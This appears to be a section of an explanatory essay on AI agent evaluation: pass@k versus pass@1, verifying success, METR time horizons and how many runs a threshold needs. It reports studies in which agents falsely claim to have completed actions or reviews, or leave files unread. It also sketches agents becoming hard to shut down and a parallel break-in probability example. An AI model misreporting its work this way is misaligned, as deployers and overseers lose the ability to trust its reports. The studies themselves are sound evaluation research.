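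Only irreversible mistakes that ruin the task belong in d. One example is emailing a confidential bid to a competitor, which may lose the contract. Emailing a customer the wrong price does not belong in d, because the agent can send a correction even though it cannot unsend the message.

### Tests reset, but the world often does not

Test designers usually restore the environment before each attempt, as Li and colleagues did. This removes the consequences of earlier failures, so pass@k describes an agent that can start over any number of times.

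Some tests include irreversible mistakes within an attempt. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) uses one environment in which stepping on a trap or wasting too many steps leaves the agent with no way to succeed. It also uses ALFWorld, a simulated household with a 50-step limit, where no action is irreversible and every failure comes from running out of steps. Traps lower the solve rate in the first environment, but the agent still gets another chance under pass@k if the tester restores the environment between attempts.

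METR has labelled its own tasks for such features. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, recorded whether an agent could easily return to the starting state, whether a weaker human worker would likely make an irreversible mistake early on, and whether the task depended on a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses. These were three of the 16 features in their "messiness" rating. Models did worse on messier tasks, but Kwa and colleagues caution that they chose the features partly because they expected them to be hard for the models of the time.

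Restarting an agent does not undo what it has already done. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software returns the agent to a point before the payment, and the agent, with no memory of having paid, sends another $500 under a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new payment, so Bob receives $1,000.

The same can happen without a crash. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) explains that an action may take effect even though the agent receives an error message, so an agent that simply retries will do it twice. The paper proposes checking whether the action has already taken effect before trying again. Without that check, a second attempt can turn a success into a failure, which the pass@k formula does not account for.

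Even a full backup may not provide a clean restart. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved file could erase changes that a colleague had made since the agent's edit. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and retain memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

A deployer can avoid some of these problems by having the agent work on copies. Programmers do this routinely. Ten attempts at a repair can each produce a separate patch, and none affects the live program until someone installs it. Working on copies makes failures harmless, but the deployer again has to recognize a successful attempt.

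### Success that stays hidden

In much professional work, a good result is not obvious and has no effect until someone acts on it. A company that asks an agent ten times whether to enter a new market gets ten recommendations, and may learn which was right only after it has committed itself. A researcher who asks which experiment to run next has the same problem. Without a verifier, the chance that either one acts on a good answer is the agent's pass@1 rate.

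Changes to business records are similar, even though they do take effect. For the failed access request described earlier, running the agent ten times on the live database would not help, because later attempts could overwrite a correct change or add duplicates. If the agent ran on ten copies instead, the company would have to work out which one was right.

Errors can stay hidden for a long time. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests agents on work that spans several office programs and counts the steps between a wrong value and the first later step that uses it. Some errors surface only in the test's final check. Others, which the paper calls silent errors, affect nothing that would reveal them. A deployer without the final check would miss both kinds.

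Lack of feedback also makes each attempt less likely to succeed. Kwa and colleagues found that the models they tested often struggled to tell whether a solution was correct without unit tests or an answer checker. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required the agent to work out a hidden function using costly probes.

### Where common autonomy tasks fall

| Task | What the deployer sees after a success | What extra attempts add |
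|---|---|---|
| Capturing a flag in a sealed exercise | The secret string | Nearly all of pass@k |
| Proving a fixed formal statement | The checker accepts the proof | Nearly all of pass@k |
| Making a program faster | A shorter running time | Nearly all of pass@k, if the timing is honest and the output is still correct |
| Lasting harm by any of many copies | Perhaps nothing until the damage surfaces | All of pass@k, with no selection |
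| Breaking into a real organization | Access to its systems | Less than pass@k if detection closes the way in |
| Repairing software | A plausible patch | An amount that depends on the available tests |
| Serving customers or updating records | A message that the work is complete | Nothing without a check, and possibly damage if the attempts are live |
| Research judgement or advice | A plausible argument | Nothing without a verifier |

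Many real tasks combine these features. Training a small AI model produces a visible score, but Kwa and colleagues note that a model that takes a minute to produce each token could score well and still be useless. More attempts would help the agent find a high score but wouldn't show whether the model was useful. In the Navier–Stokes project, Lean could check the proof, but OpenAI's staff had to judge which problem was worth the agents' time.

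In a real break-in, success is obvious, but the attacker may lose the chance to try again, so the timing of attempts matters. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of getting in on each attempt and a 30% chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut it out for good. If it makes one attempt at a time, it gets in at most 25% of the time. If ten copies attack independently and at once, before the defenders can respond, the chance that at least one gets in is 65%, which is the agent's pass@10.

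## How well agents and people recognize a successful attempt

When a good result is neither obvious nor effective on its own, the deployer must rely on the agent's or a person's judgement. Both are better than guessing but miss many failures. In one recent experiment, agents' own checks missed about four in ten wrong solutions. In another, people reviewing an agent's code failed to fix six in ten defects that researchers had planted where the supplied tests would not catch them.

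### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can rate its confidence that an attempt succeeded. These ratings are calibrated if they match how often the attempts succeed, so that about 80% of the attempts rated at 80% succeed. They discriminate if successes get higher ratings than failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn success has a higher rating than a randomly drawn failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

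An agent that solves 60% of its tasks and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing among its attempts.

Choosing among attempts requires telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and gives each answer a confidence equal to that rate. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, but all its answers to any one question get the same rating.

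Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a numerical example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten are given a score of 1. Only one answer to the second is correct, and all ten are given a score of 0. AUROC is 0.9 when all twenty answers are pooled but 0.5 within each question.

The effect on selection is easy to calculate for two independent attempts. Let A be the AUROC between attempts at the same task. If the deployer uses the attempt with the higher confidence, the chance of a correct result is

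p² + 2p(1 − p)A.

The first term covers the case where both attempts succeed, and the second covers the case where only one succeeds and the agent is more confident in that one. With a solve rate of 50%, the deployer gets a correct result 50% of the time if A is 0.5, 55% if A is 0.6, and 75% (pass@2) only if A is 1.

### What agents' confidence is worth

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton group (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. Calibration, or how closely confidence matched the actual success rate, was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination, or how well confidence separated successes from failures, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where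 some of the newest models did worse than older ones. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, on its website, the group writes that discrimination "stagnates", which fits the GAIA results better than the τ-bench results.

The Princeton AUROC compares successes with failures across different tasks, so an agent can score well by knowing which tasks are hard. A high score helps a deployer decide which tasks to delegate, but it doesn't show whether the agent could pick the best of its own ten attempts at one task.

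Studies that compare a model's answers to the same question find a weaker ability to recognize the correct ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues collected 30 answers per question from nine models. The best confidence method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 62% of the time. The best-calibrated method, a yes-or-no self-rating, did so only 52% of the time. Zhou and colleagues tested five newer models on mathematics and science, using four measures of how certain each model was of its tokens. Every measure was better at predicting which questions a model would get right than which of its answers to the same question was right.

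These were open-weight models answering questions, so the results may not carry over to the strongest agents. But agents also struggle to choose among their own attempts. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) found that extra attempts raised pass@k, but the success rate of the attempts agents chose lagged behind it (*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*). In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini looked for laws that fit scientific data and then chose among its own proposals. Going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the best proposal's score by about 5 points, but the chosen proposal's score by less than 2.

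Agents are also overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, before the attempt or after reading the finished patch. In a third version, the copy reviewing the patch had to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

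| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Seeing the patch did not help the reviewers tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it, though the differences are too small to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a failed patch, which added one line, an 85% chance of being right. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

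The reviewers in that study could read the code but not run it, which made their job harder. Seeing the work can help in other settings. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a model's confidence usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones better after it had worked through a problem than before. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79.

### When an agent says it has finished

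Most deployers see an agent's closing message rather than a probability. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service attempts by eight model families. The agent claimed to have completed an action in 45% of failed airline attempts and 47% of failed retail attempts, but only 3% of failed telecom attempts, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may suppress false claims, but the telecom tasks are only one example.

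False claims can also hide how little work an agent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files with planted defects. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In four fifths of those runs, it claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reading tedious, so the rates would probably be lower on easier tasks.

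Agents misjudge their attempts partly because they get clear signals about some errors and none about others. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software, where a malformed command produced an error message but a breach of company policy usually did not. The agent almost always reported success. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task that required the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, although its code skipped the indexes for some tables.

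Agents sometimes ignore a warning they have found themselves. In *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), agents analysed industrial data in stages, and a failed check at one stage meant that the next analysis would be invalid. Agents correctly reported the failed check in 272 cases but still took the wrong route in 201 of them. The standard instructions did not say that stopping would count as completing the task. Saying so helped some models, but 12 of the 13 still made the right decision less than half the time after a failed check.

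An agent's claim of success is also less reliable on tasks with a lower solve rate. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots. An agent based on OpenAI's Astra claimed success after 98% of its successful attempts (its true-positive rate) and 15% of its failed ones (its false-positive rate). If these rates held for every task, its claims would be right 87% of the time on a task with a solve rate of 50%, but 42% of the time on one with a solve rate of 10%. One of the two agents based on Anthropic's Opus claimed success after 34% of its failed attempts. Under the same assumption, its claims would be right 24% of the time at a solve rate of 10%.

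### When self-checking works

Agents gain more from checking their work while they can still repair it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents on command-line tasks and identified when each first had a complete solution. They recreated that state, ran the official grader on it, and compared the result with the agent's own check.

Agents checked their work in over 99% of runs. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of wrong solutions, and 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The agents repaired about half of the errors they correctly detected. Even so, their work after reaching a first complete solution raised their success rate by an average of 25 percentage points.

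Training can improve a model's ability to recognize a successful attempt. Luo and colleagues had a smaller model produce a solution and a stronger one take over to check and repair it. Training on these demonstrations raised the pass@1 of three small models by 10 to 17 points. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to check their answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to produce them. Training to produce answers did not improve checking to a similar degree, which may help explain why models' ability to tell successes from failures has lagged behind their accuracy.

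Pass@1 already includes these gains, because the agent checks and repairs its work within one attempt. If an agent could reliably recognize its own successes, its developer could let it try a task ten times within one attempt and submit the result it judged correct. Its pass@1 would then approach the pass@10 of the original agent, which tries only once per attempt.

### What human reviewers miss

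The deployer may recognize failures that the agent overlooks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who knew Python and used a coding agent to write short functions. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the supplied tests missed. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

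The programmers failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues chose defects that were hard to notice, so reviewers would presumably catch more of an agent's ordinary failures.

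Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, but careful checking also takes longer. Participants' vigilance may also have faded quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. If that pattern holds more widely, people will be least alert when reviewing agents that usually succeed.

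### Passing tests and being acceptable

A deployer who read the test results perfectly still would not know whether the work is good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

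Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program.

Maintainers are inconsistent as well. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that their projects had already merged. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a full score. After the adjustment, the agents' success rate was still 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' judgement than under the tests. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, and they had no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally have. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the result is weak evidence about what agents are capable of. It is stronger evidence that test scores overstate how much of their work is ready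 to use.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, which may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this in a small sample and found only 1 issue out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

Pass@k can be too high even if the deployer has the same tests as the grader, because a maintainer might reject the one patch that passes. A deployer who wants ready-to-use work still needs an expert to review it.

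### What review costs

Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours, checking one attempt takes 30 minutes, and the agent has a solve rate of 10%. Finding a success takes 10 checks on average, or 5 hours, so the agent saves the person 3 hours. In general, the average review time is the time per check divided by the solve rate:

| Solve rate | Average number of checks | Review time | Share of the 8-hour task |
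|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 38 minutes | 8% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 hour | 13% |
| 25% | 4 | 2 hours | 25% |
| 10% | 10 | 5 hours | 63% |
| 5% | 20 | 10 hours | 125% |

The reviewer breaks even at a solve rate of 6.25% (30 minutes divided by 8 hours). Even at a solve rate of 10%, there is a 19% chance that the first 16 attempts all fail, leaving the reviewer with nothing to use after 8 hours.

These figures assume that the agent can solve every task. Suppose instead that it solves half of the tasks 20% of the time and the other half never, which still averages 10%. A reviewer who cannot tell the two kinds apart has to give up at some point and do the task by hand. The best policy is to stop after four failed checks, which brings the average time per task to 7.4 hours, barely less than the 8 hours it takes without the agent. If the agent could identify the impossible tasks in advance, the average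 would fall to about 5.3 hours, so the ability to tell one task from another, which Rabanser and colleagues measured, can save a deployer time.

Reviewers' mistakes reduce the benefit further. At a solve rate of 10%, a reviewer who accepts every good attempt and one in ten bad ones will pick a bad one 47% of the time. Rejecting good attempts adds review time. A reviewer who never accepts a bad attempt but accepts only 68% of good ones, the rate at which the maintainers accepted human patches, would need about 15 checks, or 7.4 hours.

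The arrangement reasonably counts as delegation when review takes a small fraction of the time the task would take and the reviewer can judge the answer without working it out. In this example, an agent with an 80% solve rate meets the first condition, since the person spends 38 minutes on what would have been a day's work. At 10%, the agent still saves time, but the person spends most of a working day sorting good attempts from bad. If the person has to redo the analysis to check it, they are doing the work themselves even when the first attempt is correct.

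Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that assist a person from agents whose output takes effect without review. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

A reviewer can often save time by explaining what is wrong so the agent can revise its work, instead of waiting for a fresh attempt to succeed. If the comments raise the solve rate from 10% to 50%, the average remaining review time falls from 5 hours to 1. But the comments are hints, so the higher rate does not measure what the agent could do alone.

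## Judging autonomy by a single attempt

Scoring by pass@1 avoids the selection problem because the deployer receives only one result. Checking and retrying within a run count as part of the attempt, so the score also reflects how well the agent recognizes its own successes.

It is hard to judge autonomy by a single attempt because an attempt has no natural length. An agent may fail every time when given ten minutes but succeed every time when given a week, and both results would be reported as pass@1.

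### One long run or ten short ones

Suppose a tester has the budget for ten short runs at a task, each with a 20% chance of success. The pass@10 is 89%. The tester could instead use the same budget for one long run, in which the agent makes up to ten tries, checks each one and submits the first it accepts. If it rejects all ten, it reports failure.

Let a be the share of correct tries that the agent accepts, b the share of wrong ones that it accepts, and r the chance that it rejects a try. If the tries are independent, the long run delivers a correct result with probability

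pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) × (1 − r^10).

| Agent's check | Correct tries accepted (a) | Wrong tries accepted (b) | Delivers a correct result | Delivers a wrong result | Reports failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Weak | 90% | 39% | 37% | 63% | under 1% |
| Strong | 90% | 5% | 75% | 17% | 8% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 11% |

The weak check has roughly the error rates implied by Luo and colleagues' experiments on command-line tasks. Using that check, the agent stops after two tries on average, usually with a wrong answer and most of its budget unused. With a perfect check, the long run's pass@1 equals the short runs' pass@10.

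One long run differs from ten short ones because the agent can build on its earlier work, which many long tasks require. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Ten short runs might all end at the same early stage, so that pass@10 is zero on a task that one long run would solve. But an agent that adopts a wrong idea early may keep it throughout a long run, and a fresh start gives it another chance. Whether one long run or several short ones would do better at equal cost depends on the task.

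METR suggested a way around this in its 2024 protocol. For tasks such as building a bioweapon, where one success among many parallel attempts would be enough, METR would give the agent about ten times the budget. The agent could then choose between parallel efforts, repeated tries and one big attempt, and the score would still be a pass@1.

### What a rule has to fix

A rule based on pass@1 needs limits on tokens, time and cost, because each limit misses something that another covers. A time limit alone does little to restrain an agent that can start copies of itself. The system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, had about 10,000 agents working at once. A token limit covers all the copies but counts a cheap model's tokens the same as an expensive model's. A cost limit allows comparison between models, and with human workers, but the same sum buys a larger attempt each time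 prices fall, so the rule has to specify which date's prices apply.

METR's protocol recommends a computing budget of at least twice what the human labour would cost. For a task that takes a person eight hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600. METR added in 2024 that agents generally did not make good use of much larger budgets. The Navier–Stokes proof, which took millions of dollars' worth of computing, shows that the strongest systems now can, so a cap based on the 2024 observation may be too low.

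The rule must also cover the agent's software and settings. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one version of the surrounding software and 34.9% with the other. DeepSWE-preview dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature went from 1 to 0. If the rule is about what a model could do, testers should look for the best setup on separate practice tasks and keep it fixed for the real test, as METR does.

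Finally, someone has to decide which runs count. METR restarts runs when its own infrastructure breaks, checks whether the agent had enough tokens, and has several people review runs in which the agent may have cheated. These precautions are sensible, but a developer that could discard runs after seeing the scores would again be choosing among attempts. The grounds for discarding a run should be written into the rule before testing starts.

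### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure turns single-attempt success rates into a length of task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task, within token and time limits, and fits a curve to the results:

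chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where the same curve crosses 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/s).

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. The people METR times have little background knowledge of the task, so the comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer.

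METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours for a 50% success rate and 63 minutes for 80%.

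Estimates for the longest tasks are very uncertain. Two weeks later METR corrected a mistake in its analysis. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the same model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and the model solved most of them. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The November update adds longer tasks.

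The human times are another source of error. METR (2026) measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A blogger's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether one model has reached a particular threshold. For example, a threshold of eight hours would fall within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, and running the same tasks again would barely narrow that interval.

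METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that horizons on real work are far shorter. It compares a projection of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, the projected 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, while the companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

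That is a large gap, even though the 26.7 hours is a projection and not a METR measurement. Part of it may come from tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length. If 15% of real requests are impossible as worded, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. An 80% threshold on real work therefore partly measures how well people specify their requests.

### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

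The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these results in 2025. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time at two hours succeeds a quarter of the time at four. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h, where h is the 50% horizon, and setting it equal to 0.99 gives about 0.014h. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

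The measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The o3 and GPT-5 figures below are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, Ord's model | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min | 0.18 |
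| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min | 0.07 |

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% solve rate, six runs of a task would all end the same way only 3% of the time, rather than two thirds.

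Ord's model could still describe each task if failure rates differ between tasks. Hard tasks would then lower the success rate even at short lengths, and easy ones would keep it higher at long lengths. Averaging over such a mixture always gives an 80% horizon of less than 0.32h, which fits the table.

Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small change in the success rate can greatly shift an 80% horizon in the range where difficulty hardly rises.

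The choice of curve matters even more at higher reliability. For Claude Opus 4.6, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, while extending METR's curve gives 9 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What a 50% score leaves open

A 50% score, like any suite average, can hide which tasks the agent always solves, as it does for GPT-5. Publishing the number of successes for each task would show this, and it requires no extra runs if the tester has already repeated each task.

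Scores that combine several difficulty levels can hide more. METR's 2024 protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, from a few minutes to a month, adds up the average success rate at each level to get L, and converts this into a horizon of 4^L/60 hours. One hypothetical agent in the protocol solves 94% of tasks lasting several minutes and none that take a week, and scores 1.7 hours. Another solves only 70% of the tasks lasting several minutes but 20% of the month-long ones, and scores 2.8 hours. METR says evaluators should assume the second score is misleading. Only the second agent would cross a two-hour autonomy threshold, although the first is more dependable on any task of up to an hour.

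### How many runs a legal threshold needs

Scores vary between runs of the same test suite, even with a fixed setup. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points between runs, with a median of 1.5.

From this they calculated how many runs per agent it takes to detect a difference between two agents, with an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A legal threshold is a simpler case, because the line itself has no noise. The same calculation then needs about half as many runs:

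| True difference | Runs per agent to compare two agents | Runs to compare one agent with a fixed line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 1 |
| 2 points | 9 | 5 |
| 1 point | 36 | 18 |

An 80% chance of detecting a real difference is low for a legal decision. With a 500-task suite, raising it to 95% takes 8 runs for a two-point difference and 30 for a one-point difference. Eight runs would be a reasonable minimum, with more if the score is within two points of the threshold. A suite of 100 similar tasks would need about five times as many runs, because each run averages over fewer tasks.

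These numbers are enough if the law sets the line as a score on a named suite. If the line is meant to apply to a wider class of work, the choice of tasks adds an error that repeated runs can't remove. Milletarì and Kundu give the formula for M tasks with N attempts at each:

squared standard error = (τ² + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M

The term τ² is the variance of the solve rates between tasks, and only a larger M reduces its effect. For Devstral-2's 63.5%, the formula gives a standard error of about 2.2 points after one run of the suite and 1.9 after ten. Further runs would barely reduce the error, so a regulator who has already run the suite ten times would do better to pay for new tasks.

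Under METR's protocol, if the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the tester either reruns all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold or treats the model as above it. The calculation must correct for early stopping, because a developer who checks after every round and stops at the first favourable result gets several chances to pass. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the developer, who is usually the one able to pay for more runs.

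### Actors who can retry cheaply

Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, understates the danger from someone who can run an agent a thousand times and needs only one success. METR concedes in its protocol that going from 0% to 10% on a task should count for more than going from 70% to 80%, but the protocol still averages over runs.

A rule based on a single success gives unstable results. Suppose a model crosses the autonomy threshold if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and it has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. Two testers who each run the ten-attempt test will disagree 45% of the time. A developer who runs the test three times has a 72% chance of getting at least one run with no successes, and could publish only that run.

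METR's other reason is that most of its tasks are routine steps, and an agent would have to complete dozens of them in a row to gather resources and become hard to shut down. At a 10% solve rate, an agent has a one in a thousand chance of completing even three in a row. But this assumes one try per step. If an agent can recognize a failed step and try again, up to 50 tries per step, it completes 24 steps in a row 88% of the time. A low pass@1 on short tasks is therefore reassuring only if retrying takes a lot of time or money, failed steps do lasting damage, or the agent can't tell that it has failed.

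Testers can answer much of the objection by allowing retries within a single attempt. If the feared actor could make 50 tries at each step and has a program that checks the results, testers should give the agent the same number of tries and the same program. The resulting pass@1 would include the benefit of retrying, but it wouldn't reflect an actor's ability to pick out the successes by personal expertise unless the testers also supplied an expert.

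## Picking the best of several attempts with a learned verifier

A deployer with no expert and no reliable checking program can still run several attempts and have a trained model choose one. The success rate of this method, best-of-n with a learned verifier, usually falls between pass@1 and pass@k, because the verifier picks better than chance but misses some successes. Unlike pass@k, this rate measures what the deployer would receive, because the test's grader doesn't help choose the attempt.

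The gain depends mostly on how often the verifier accepts failed attempts. If an agent succeeds on 10% of attempts and makes ten of them, the deployer gets a correct result about half the time with a verifier that accepts 5% of failures, and about a third of the time with one that accepts 20%.

### Ways of choosing

The simplest selector is a majority vote, which submits the most common final answer. It needs no trained verifier, but it works only if a program can compare the answers, as it can with numbers. Ten patches for the same bug will probably all differ, even if several are correct.

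*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if a model's most common answer is wrong, extra attempts can make a vote among them less accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over a thousand attempts is then almost certain to be wrong, while a single attempt has a 30% chance of being right. If the wrong answers were scattered, with none above 10%, the same vote would almost certainly be right.

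Both effects appear in the data Bay and Yearick analysed, which contain 256 answers from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to each of 500 mathematics problems. The model solved 88% of the problems at least once, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where most answers were wrong but the wrong answers differed from one another.

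Other selectors score each attempt. A reward model is trained to do this, while a judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an attempt or to accept or reject it. Both can assess patches and reports as well as numerical answers. In a 2024 experiment with 10,000 answers per MATH problem, Brown and colleagues compared a plain majority vote, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems solved at least once by more than 15 percentage points. The largest gain in the share of problems for which a selector chose a correct answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

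Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier, school-level problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases. The reward model therefore failed despite having evidence that a better verifier could have used.

No selector can help if every attempt is wrong. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports results for three models that each gave 16 responses to 150 questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer was among the responses 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, a perfect selector could have picked the correct answer in only 43% of cases.

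For software, a model can also write tests and run each attempt against them. Even tests written by people can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, had tests that gave different results on different runs of the same patch. A deployer who makes many attempts and keeps the first to pass may keep one that passed by chance.

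Some systems use more than one method to select an attempt. *LatentSift* (2026) tests a four-stage procedure for software agents that uses both a learned verifier and generated tests. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses unit tests where they exist and otherwise relies on the agent to choose among its own attempts, which has the weaknesses of self-judgement described earlier.

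### The success formula and its ceiling

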